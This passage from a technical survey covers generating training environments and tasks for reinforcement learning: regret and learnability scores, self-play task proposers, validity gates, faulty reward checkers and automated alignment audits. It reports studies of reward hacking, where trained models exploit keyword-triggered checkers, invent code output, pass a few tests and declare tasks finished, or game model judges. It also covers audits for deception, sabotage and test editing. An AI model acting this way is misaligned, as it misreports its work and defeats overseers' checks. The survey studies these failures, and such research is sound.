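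| Source of the levels | Agent's mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels with the highest learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

Each row uses the agent trained by that method, and the first row uses the same agent as the last, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the regret estimates, which were meant to exclude impossible levels, filled the buffers with levels that were hardly more learnable than random ones. The agent had already mastered most of the levels they chose.

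### Learnability, and the defence of regret

Rutherford and colleagues propose using learnability itself, p(1 − p), as the fitness, where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second is the room left for improvement. The product is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for levels it solves half the time. Their method, Sampling For Learnability, tries the current agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), trains on them for a while and then samples again. By default, it keeps 1,000 of 5,000 levels and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels.

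Rutherford and colleagues compared the trained agents on 10,000 random but solvable levels. In the single-robot task, every method did about equally well on average, including plain training on random levels. The methods differed on the levels each agent found hardest. The researchers reran each agent on its worst levels so that bad luck in the first run would not count against it. Training on learnable levels gave clearly better results there than PLR, ACCEL or training on random levels. With four robots at once, it beat all three, and PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels. In Minigrid, the standard set of grid mazes, most methods tied on hand-designed test mazes, and training on learnable levels led only on the worst-case levels.

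The same experiments also provide the best evidence for using regret as a fitness. In JaxNav a solver can check whether a path to the goal exists, and on a solvable level the best possible success rate is 1, so true regret is 1 − p. Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent on the solvable levels with the highest 1 − p. This agent matched the learnability agent on both worst-case and hand-designed levels, which suggests that regret is a sound fitness and that PVL and MaxMC are bad estimates of it.

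However, much of this depended on the solver. When Rutherford and colleagues ranked unrestricted random levels by 1 − p, performance was poor because unsolvable levels ranked highest. Without a solvability check, 1 − p is just the failure rate. The defence therefore applies to environments where checking solvability takes little compute, and a designer without a solver still needs an estimate.

Mead and colleagues offer one that needs no solver. At any moment of an attempt, the reward collected so far plus V is a forecast of the total return. If V is exact and the environment is deterministic, the highest forecast reached during the attempt is a lower bound on what the best agent could get. Subtracting the forecast n steps later from the highest one up to that point gives an estimate of regret (with discounting left out):

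Gₙ = max over j from 0 to n of [ r₀ + … + rⱼ₋₁ + V(sⱼ) ] − [ r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ) ]

Here sⱼ is the state after j steps and rⱼ is the reward for the next step. The estimate is large when the agent had good prospects and lost them, for instance by coming close to the goal and then moving away. The full score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages this over different values of n and over every starting point in the attempt. A value function that overestimates positions from which the goal is unreachable would give sealed mazes high scores, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the agent has never solved.

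They then trained agents on levels chosen using each score and tested the agents on hand-designed levels. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Levels chosen by | Mazes solved | Mazes with a key solved | Sokoban solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
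| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

A bad estimate can make training much worse than using random levels. In the key mazes, the agent reached 3% when trained using PLR with PVL, compared with 52% when trained on random levels. MNA was by far the best score there, but under ACCEL it did much worse than MaxMC in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may do better in domains like this, where a large share of the levels with a nonzero score are already difficult. No score in the table is best in all three environments.

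### Levels decided by chance

A maze has two long corridors, and the agent has time to explore only one. At each attempt the program randomly picks which corridor holds the goal, and the agent can see the goal only from the end of the corridor. Every agent, however good, succeeds half the time. The agent's return of 0.5 is therefore the best achievable, so its true regret is zero and it has nothing to learn on this level. Yet the level's learnability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest value possible.

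PAIRED's estimate is no better on a coin-flip level. If the antagonist makes four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, so its best return averages 0.94. The protagonist's average return is 0.5, so the difference is about 0.44. With a single antagonist attempt the expected difference would be zero, and with very many it would approach 0.5. Dennis and colleagues took the best of several attempts to reduce noise and approximate the optimal return more closely, but on a level of pure chance the difference this produces comes from luck rather than skill.

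The table compares the coin flip with ordinary levels. It assumes two equally skilled agents, four antagonist attempts and an accurate value function.

| Level | True regret | Failure rate | PAIRED estimate | MaxMC | PVL or learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed maze | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound maze, solved 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
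| Sound maze, solved 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two rows differ only in true regret, so none of these scores can separate a half-learned maze from a coin flip. MNA can't either, because half of the attempts start with a prediction of 0.5 and end with no reward, which gives the level a positive score. The rule about unsolved levels doesn't apply, since the agent has solved the level before.

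Training makes the problem worse. As the agent improves, its success rate on a sound maze rises past 50%, while its success rate on the coin flip stays there. PAIRED's estimate can never exceed the protagonist's failure rate, so once the protagonist solves every sound maze more than 56% of the time, no sound maze can score above 0.44 and the coin flip ranks first. More attempts per level help against lucky scores but not against this problem, because the coin flip's measured success rate of one half is correct.

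Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic environments in which the agent either wins or loses, which excludes the coin flip. For graded rewards they suggest an analogous score, the variance of a level's returns, which would presumably favour noisy levels in the same way.

Their limit does not exclude a case similar to the coin flip, in which the only randomness is in creating the level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. An agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one level and on the right in another, but the agent cannot see which level it is in. It receives a reward of 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning the other way. Each level is deterministic, but an agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so learnability is again 0.25.

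This time true regret is high as well. A policy written for one of the two levels would always score 1 on it, while guessing averages 0, so regret is 1 on each level. No single policy can lower it on both at once, which violates the condition in Dennis and colleagues' proof that some policy succeeds on every solvable level. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, so their regret is at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the two T-shaped mazes, even though the agent could still improve on the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

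If the program redrew the goal's position at every attempt, the agent's experience would be the same but its true regret would be zero. The coin flip causes errors in estimates of regret, whereas the T-mazes are a problem even when regret is measured exactly.

Beukman and colleagues show the effect most plainly in a game with 64 levers, where one lever pays 1 and the others pay −1. The adversary chooses whether the agent can see which lever is correct, and if it can't, all payments are ten times as large. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average, while the best possible payment is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret can't exceed 2. They gave PLR the exact regret as its score, and it trained the agent almost entirely on levels with the answer hidden. On those levels the agent guessed correctly about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate,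 but it also failed on levels where the answer was visible.

Their remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), plays the regret game several times. After the first round, it freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels chosen so far. It then plays again, using only levels the agent can tell apart from those. In the lever game, this agent did equally well on hidden levers and solved every level with a visible answer. ReMiDi also did better than PLR on ordinary mazes when the adversary could choose T-mazes instead.

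Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to include levels with regret that no agent can reduce. They say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because crude estimates of regret favor such levels less consistently than exact regret does. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which observations can arise in which levels. They could compute this exactly in their small environments, but doing so may be impractical in a large simulator.

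### Scoring zero when every attempt fails

A blunter way to keep out impossible levels is to go back to using the failure rate as the fitness, but cancel it when the agent never succeeds. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in Q-DEG, a search for scenes in which a vision-language-action model fails. Such a model controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate.

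The search varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the light and the colours. The model attempts each scene four times. The fitness is the share of failed attempts, except that it is zero if all four fail. To get the descriptor, the program compresses the model's internal activations at the start of an attempt to two numbers, which it sorts into a 100 by 100 grid. Afterwards, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts in the scenes the search found.

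The rule excludes every impossible scene, but it also discards many feasible ones that are hard in the intended way. If the model succeeds at a scene 10% of the time, all four attempts fail with probability 0.9⁴, so the search discards that scene about 66% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, it discards the scene 96% of the time. Using 20 attempts instead of four would lower the discard rate for a scene with a 10% success rate to 12%, but would take five times as much computation.

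For a scene with success rate p, the average fitness is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁴

This is highest at a success rate of about 37%, so on average the search favours moderately hard scenes over very hard ones. PAIRED's estimate for two equally skilled agents has the same formula when the antagonist gets four attempts, and a scene decided by a coin flip again scores 0.44.

How much the discarded scenes matter depends on the goal. The rule works well for Zhao and colleagues, who want training data, because a scene without a single success gives the model nothing to imitate. Someone who wants to know where the robot is unsafe would need the scenes in which it always fails, but Q-DEG gives those the same score as scenes in which it never fails.

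There may be many of them. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues drew 800 scenes for each of three models, uniformly from the whole permitted range. For the three models, 0, 29 and 179 scenes produced both successes and failures, and the models failed consistently on most of the others. A search on the plain failure rate would have found top scores almost everywhere in that range. Nobody checked how many of these scenes were impossible and how many were merely too hard for the model.

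Fine-tuning on the scenes from Q-DEG raised average success over four test sets from 52% to 56% for the first model, from 61% to 79% for the second and from 67% to 81% for the third. Models fine-tuned on scenes from random sampling near the default layout, or from a search without the archive, had lower average success in every case. Success on the original tasks fell by 2 to 7 percentage points. The competing methods differed from Q-DEG in how they proposed scenes, so the comparison does not show how much the zero rule contributed. Three of the four test sets consisted of scenes that the search methods had found, with at least one recorded success in each scene. The gains are therefore weak evidence about scenes in which the original model had failed every time.

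## When language models write the tasks: ill-posed problems and faulty checkers

A language model can write programming exercises, logic puzzles or simulated offices, and then attempt them itself. But no program can check whether a task written in English has a solution as reliably as a path-finding algorithm can check whether a maze has one.

### Paying a proposer for difficulty

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes the loop that many later systems build on. One language model plays two roles: as the proposer it writes tasks, and as the solver it attempts them. The tasks are small Python programs, because running a program shows what the correct answer is. In one type of task, the solver has to predict a program's output. Training then repeats these steps:

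1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output.
3. The solver predicts the output several times. The share of correct predictions is its success rate, s.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the solver's correct predictions more likely, and makes the proposer more likely to write tasks like those that earned a high reward.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, has the same two roles. It compares answers by a fixed rule instead of running code, as Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE*.

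The proposer's reward depends on s. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the Absolute Zero reward as 1 − s, paid only if the solver succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. Kwan and colleagues instead use a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, as do Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*:

1 − 2 × |s − ½|

Suppose the proposer writes a problem about when a parcel will arrive if it is sent on 3 April and delivery takes ten days. The solver always gets this right, so the task scores zero under both formulas. If the proposer writes the date as 03/04, some readers will take it to mean 4 March. A solver that picks each reading half the time has a success rate of one half, so the task scores 0.5 under the first formula and 1.0, the maximum, under the second. This is another version of the coin-flip level, and the proposer can create it by leaving out a single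 detail.

Huang and colleagues warn that rewarding medium difficulty often leads the proposer to create artificial difficulty by writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) give no difficulty reward for tasks the solver never gets right, because they think such tasks are probably ill-posed, ambiguous or unsolvable. That rule excludes questions without an answer, but the parcel question lies in the middle of the range they reward most. A later step in their method would probably catch it, since they train the solver only on tasks where its repeated answers mostly agree with the proposer's. That step also discards sound tasks that the solver usually gets wrong.

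### A gate on the data, or a better reward

Designers can respond to bad tasks by changing the reward or by adding a gate, a pass-or-fail test that keeps bad tasks out of the training data. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward and the gate separately in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero. All runs used the same 4-billion-parameter base model, which both proposed and solved the tasks.

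The gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished and produced the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal the software could parse entered the pool of training tasks.

The solver's reward came in two versions. The grounded version gave 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency version did not use the interpreter. The solver answered each question 16 times, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 that matched it, so an answer given 12 times earned 0.75.

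In both versions, the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy over eight attempts. Accuracy meant agreement with the interpreter's output in the grounded version, and with the output the proposer had claimed for its program in the other.

Pu and colleagues also built a parallel version of the Python task to rule out other explanations. It used a tiny artificial language that the base model had never seen, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in this language evaluates to exactly one whole number, so a program could not give different outputs on different runs.

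| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
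| Off | Its own claim | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, accuracy started at 0.14. It rose well above that in every run with the gate and fell below 0.01 in every run without it. The ungated models also got worse at finding a program's input and writing code, two tasks outside their training.

The collapse happened in two ways. With the self-consistency reward, the solver can earn the maximum by giving the same answer 16 times, even if that answer is wrong. All 16 answers then earn the same reward, leaving no differences for the solver to learn from. In the ungated runs, the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks earned more reward than clean ones once the solver had settled on a false consensus, because agreement was easiest to reach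 on ambiguous tasks.

A grounded solver cannot earn a reward that way, but the ungated pool filled with programs whose output varied. Some depended on the random order in which Python stores certain data, others on how it displays decimals or on side effects. A correct prediction on such programs is partly luck, so the solver learns little even from an accurate reward. This failure did not occur in the twin, where ambiguous programs are impossible, and the grounded solvers there stayed close to their starting accuracy.

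The twin therefore supports the explanation, but it is only weak evidence that a gate helps a grounded solver. Pu and colleagues measured the grounded solver's accuracy on 150 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to distinguish the ungated run (0.58) from the gated runs (0.60 to 0.63).

### A grounded proposer and a leaking gate

Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistent solver, the run with the grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps than the one whose proposer relied on its own claims. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which 16 answers agree more readily, so the solver reaches a false consensus sooner. Both final accuracies were near zero, and with the gate on, the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

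This result comes from comparing two training runs, and the twin does not clearly repeat it. In the twin, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the other at 0.18, so the grounded proposer seems, if anything, to have limited the damage.

The leak-rate experiment is more informative for anyone whose gate is imperfect. Pu and colleagues let through a fraction ε of the programs that failed the test, using the self-consistency reward and a proposer that relied on its own claims. At ε = 0.05, accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but only 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

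A broader average over several kinds of test showed the collapse later. At ε = 0.40 it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model had almost entirely lost the skill it was training on.

Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by a 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to the strict run's until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This is puzzling because the same leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy. Either late leaks do more harm than early ones, or training runs vary so much that single comparisons are unreliable.

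With a strict gate, the solver learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old ones, and stopped improving after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Letting in some bad tasks enlarged the pool only after training had collapsed.

It is also uncertain how long the gate protects a self-consistent solver. The gate removes ambiguous programs, but giving the same answer every time still earns the maximum reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a study of training on large problem collections in which every reward computed from the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse. Even the most stable settings failed by about 1,000 steps. The gated runs lasted at most 700 steps, so they may have stopped too early to show collapse.

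### Rewarding what a task teaches

Many researchers attribute instability in these loops to the reward. Two tasks with the same success rate can differ greatly in what the solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* improves the reward by estimating whether training on a proposed task would help the solver with a set of reference problems.

The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of a model's loss shows how the loss changes as the parameters change, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a proposed task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed task then lowers the reference loss by approximately

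η × ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. A task can raise this number merely by having a long gradient, so the reward divides by both lengths:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which lies between −1 and 1. A proposer rewarded this way has less incentive to write the ambiguous parcel question, because an even split between two readings no longer produces a reward by itself. The experiments did not test this directly.

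In coding self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems. Average coding accuracy was 58.4% with the new reward and 56.9% with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. On mathematics tests, the averages were 50.4% and 47.7%. Both comparisons cover three runs per method. A single run trained only on the solver's objective scored 55.0% on coding and 48.0% on mathematics, so the difficulty reward did not improve mathematics accuracy over training the solver alone.

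Part of this lead comes from extra computation. A run with the gradient reward took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used 69 GPU-hours, the lead was about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

The gradient reward also produced degenerate tasks. In a second experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for the proof checker Lean. It was given a seed theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient on that proof was the reference. The easiest way to match the gradient is to repeat the seed theorem. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of their seeds. At one checkpoint, 77.5% only changed the names. Under the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by iteration 40.

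These copies are all valid theorems with valid proofs, so a validity check would admit them. Multiplying the reward by 1 minus the word overlap between the proposal and its seed kept near-copies below 0.5%. The solver also needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to match the number of theorems proved with the difficulty reward after 150 iterations. At iteration 150 the totals were close, at 2,031 and 2,010 of 3,323 theorems, from one run each.

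These results are consistent with those of Pu and colleagues, because *CompassPlay* computes its reward only from verified solutions. *CompassPlay* shows that a better reward helps once a validity check is in place. Pu and colleagues show that their rewards failed without such a check, but they tested only a narrow range of rewards. Their proposer's reward, 1 minus the solver's accuracy, is highest when the solver never succeeds, so it most favors programs whose output nobody can predict. A reward that gave nothing for such programs might have kept more of them out of a pool with no validity check.

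Several systems combine the two remedies. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) discards tasks that fail a validity check and gives the proposer zero reward for them. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) multiplies the proposer's reward by a validity term, so the proposer gets no reward for an invalid optimisation problem. Combining the remedies seems the sensible default, since the check has to run anyway, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from cleaner data and how much from the proposer learning to avoid invalid tasks.

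### Tasks that no program can check

Running a program twice and comparing the outputs is an easy test, but an essay question has no program output to compare. For such tasks, Kwan and colleagues built a loop in which a proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a question, summary task or plan based on it. The solver does not see the article and has to search for information. A frozen copy of the original model writes a list of criteria from the article and judges the solver's answer against them.

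The judge also applies two gates: the task must refer to things the solver can identify, and it must be about the article. Kwan and colleagues found that without these gates, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks unrelated to the article. They say this exploited the reward, but they don't say exactly how. One plausible explanation is that the criteria still came from the article, so a vague question would get a middling mark more or less by accident, and middling marks give the proposer the highest reward.

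The solver also exploited the judge's tendency to give long answers higher marks by writing longer and longer answers, so Kwan and colleagues added a penalty for length. With both safeguards, the average score over eight tests rose from 24.4 to 34.8 for the model that improved most.

Other judges have similar biases. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead a judge. On average, the models preferred the right answer between 36% and 54% of the time without written criteria, and between 64% and 84% with them. A gate that relies on a model's judgement is therefore subject to errors that running a program avoids.

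Huang and colleagues work on tool use and logic puzzles, where programs can check more. Their proposer receives a "skill", a package containing rules, examples and a validation program for one type of task. For tasks written with a skill, the reward follows the medium-difficulty formula if the task passes every check and is 0 otherwise. Self-play without skills produced no valid logic puzzles, so they had no score to report for it. The model apparently could not write a sound puzzle unaided, which is a different problem from a proposer learning to cheat.

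One of their checks compares the solver's most common answer with the proposer's. For the ambiguous parcel question, the two answers would agree about half the time, so the check would remove only about half of such tasks. It would also reject a sound problem if the solver kept making the same mistake on it.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Even a well-posed task needs a checker, which can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Language models can tolerate a surprising number of both errors if they occur at random.

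Suppose a checker accepts a fraction f⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction f⁻ of correct ones, regardless of what the answers look like. Wrong answers then earn f⁺ on average, and correct ones 1 − f⁻. The difference is

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, so learning depends mainly on J, the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. If the checker rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, J is 0.6 instead of 1, and the model learns the same thing more slowly. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

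Gupta and Joshi collected results that mostly fit this account. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. In a study with a fixed training budget, random errors reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

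An error that depends on the content of an answer is more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with checkers they had deliberately damaged. Some checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword, and the model's accuracy depended on which keyword it was. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, a model trained with an intact checker reached 85.6%, while accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one harmless keyword and fell to 0.6% with another.

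With the harmless keyword, the model mostly kept calculating properly and inserted the word. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, which left nothing to learn from. The other keyword was associated with program code, and the model started writing code and inventing the code's output. Proper calculation then scored below the group average, so training suppressed it.

Which errors a model finds depends on how much more reward an answer earns when it contains the trigger and how often the model produces the trigger before training. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy in these experiments followed the product of these two quantities. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

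The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will affect training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the correct one with a checker that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker had a lower error rate, but accuracy collapsed under it, whereas accuracy levelled off under the two-sided one. A checker can make few errors on a fixed set of answers and still fail once a model trains against it, much as an exploit in one maze in a thousand hardly affects a random sample.

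False negatives did less harm in the same experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and caught up later.

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors in their checkers, but existing checkers also have errors that a model can exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model served as the judge, and generic opening phrases could mislead it. After a second model was trained against this judge, 94% of the second model's outputs consisted of such a phrase. With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

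Models do not always learn to exploit faulty tests more often as they train. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false positives that occur naturally in a set of software tests already in use, rather than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests for short Python programs raised the reward during training by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other tests. The share of reward from false positives did not grow over 800 steps.

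The direction of the errors depends largely on the type of checker. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Software tests and language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones, though there are many exceptions. On one mathematics test, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In one exception, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair.

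In a search over tasks, however, random errors are less harmless than these training results suggest. If a solver's true success rate on a task is p, the checker reports on average

s = f⁺ + J × p

An easy task with p = 1 and a checker that randomly rejects half of all correct answers has a measured success rate of one half. It earns the maximum reward for medium difficulty, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it. An impossible task has p = 0, so its measured success rate is the checker's false-positive rate, f⁺. If that rate is only 10% and errors are independent, at least one of eight attempts will appear to succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), so the rule that cancels the reward when every attempt fails misses most impossible tasks. At the judge's false-positive rate of 33.6%, it would miss 96% of them.

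### What unfiltered environments cost

Most of the evidence on checker errors comes from short mathematics problems and small models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for long tasks in which an agent uses tools. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to being one. It studies environments in which an agent types commands on a simulated computer and a set of tests decides whether it did the job.

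They started with TMax, a public collection of about 14,400 such environments made for training. The language model GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, setup files and tests without running them, and judged only 35.8% of the environments to be free of defects. The most common defect, found in 40.4% of them, was a checker so weak that an agent could pass without doing the task. Other defects included missing files, tests that contradicted the instructions, and answers left where the agent could read them. The defect-free share was lower in two other collections, at 10.1% and 3.3%.

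Yao and colleagues then removed every remaining task that an agent running GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500 environments, less than 30% of the collection. They trained four models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters on these environments, and compared the improvement with that of the same models trained on all of TMax. The improvement from the filtered set was on average 106% larger on one test of terminal skills and 30% larger on a second, harder test.

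These figures probably don't measure the effect of faulty checkers alone. The filter removed tasks that were too hard as well as broken ones. The scores for the full collection came from the TMax developers' own report, and Yao and colleagues had to change a few settings, such as where the simulated computers ran. The direction of the result is consistent across model sizes, but its magnitude is less certain.

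The filtered set still contains defective environments. A second language model judged 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called sound.

In an earlier experiment with unfiltered environments from another collection, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. Reward and scores on similar tasks rose during training, but scores on outside benchmarks fell. The agent had mostly learned to pass a few of the tests and then declare the task finished. When they started from a model that had first learned a wider range of skills from examples, the same training improved the outside scores. A model that can do the task properly seems less likely to learn the shortcut, though the evidence comes from one collection.

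Variety in subject area added relatively little. Yao and colleagues sorted the filtered environments into eight subject areas and trained an agent on about 800 environments from only two of them. On about 300 held-out tasks from all eight areas, its success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%. Training on all eight areas raised it to 53.9%. The two-area set therefore produced more than three quarters of the improvement, though a coverage score would rate it far lower than the full set.

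## When the search looks for scenarios in which a model misbehaves

A task with a test that nobody can pass is defective in a training set, but an evaluator may include one on purpose to find out whether a coding assistant cheats. The assistant has to repair a program without changing the tests, and one test requires a result that no correct program gives. The assistant cheats if it edits that test instead of reporting the problem.

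This kind of search aims to find scenarios that elicit misbehavior the model would also show in real use. Nobody can measure that during the search, so the search uses another language model's score of the behavior as its proxy fitness. A degenerate solution is a scenario that scores high for misbehavior but reveals little about how the model would behave outside it.

### How an audit builds and scores a scenario

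Researchers call this work automated alignment auditing. Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three language models: an auditor, the audited model and a judge. (Anthropic calls the audited model the "target", which is different from the target of a search.) *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built its own audits on Petri.

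1. A person writes a seed, an instruction that describes the behaviour to look for and a situation that might bring it out.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the audited model's standing instructions and defines the software tools that the model can use.
3. The audited model acts. The auditor plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call, so the files and computers in the scenario need not exist.
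4. If the model refuses or suspects a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Each attempt is a branch.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user.

The fourth step makes each audit a small search. If a model misbehaves in 5% of branches by chance, an auditor that tries ten branches has a 40% chance of finding at least one bad one. Souly and colleagues therefore report the outcome on the last branch, on any branch, and on average.

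The larger search is over seeds, and people still do much of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends drafting many seeds, dropping the redundant or uninformative ones, testing the rest on a few models and revising them after reading the transcripts. These can include older models that misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can bring out the behaviour at all.

Bloom, another open-source tool, analyses a description of a behaviour in one stage and drafts varied scenarios in the next. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used these two stages, along with Petri and handwritten cases, to assemble 904 scenarios. They wrote their own software to run the scenarios and judge the results. People reviewed every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behaviour.

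An evolutionary algorithm can take over the writing of seeds by having a language model vary and combine those whose transcripts score highest. If the judge's score were the whole fitness, variations on one successful trick could soon fill the archive, so a designer might add a bonus for unusual behaviour. A simple composite fitness is

F = s + w × (1 − f)

where s is the judge's score from 0 to 1, f is the share of stored seeds that brought out the same behaviour, and w is the weight of the bonus.

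Suppose w is 0.5. If a seed clearly gets the model to deceive a user (s = 0.8), and 60% of stored seeds do the same, its fitness is 1.0. A seed with a lower score for sabotage (s = 0.6), which only 1% of stored seeds brought out, has a fitness of about 1.1 and ranks higher, which is useful if the sabotage is real.

### Invited, defensible and imagined misdeeds

The easiest way to get an assistant to edit a test is to tell it that editing tests is fine. An auditor told to find misbehaviour can drift towards this without anyone intending it. Souly and colleagues told their auditor that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. It sometimes changed a harmless task, improving a model's mathematics, into training a model to solve students' homework instead of teaching them, and some models then refused to help. Removing the instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse less often, but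 a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

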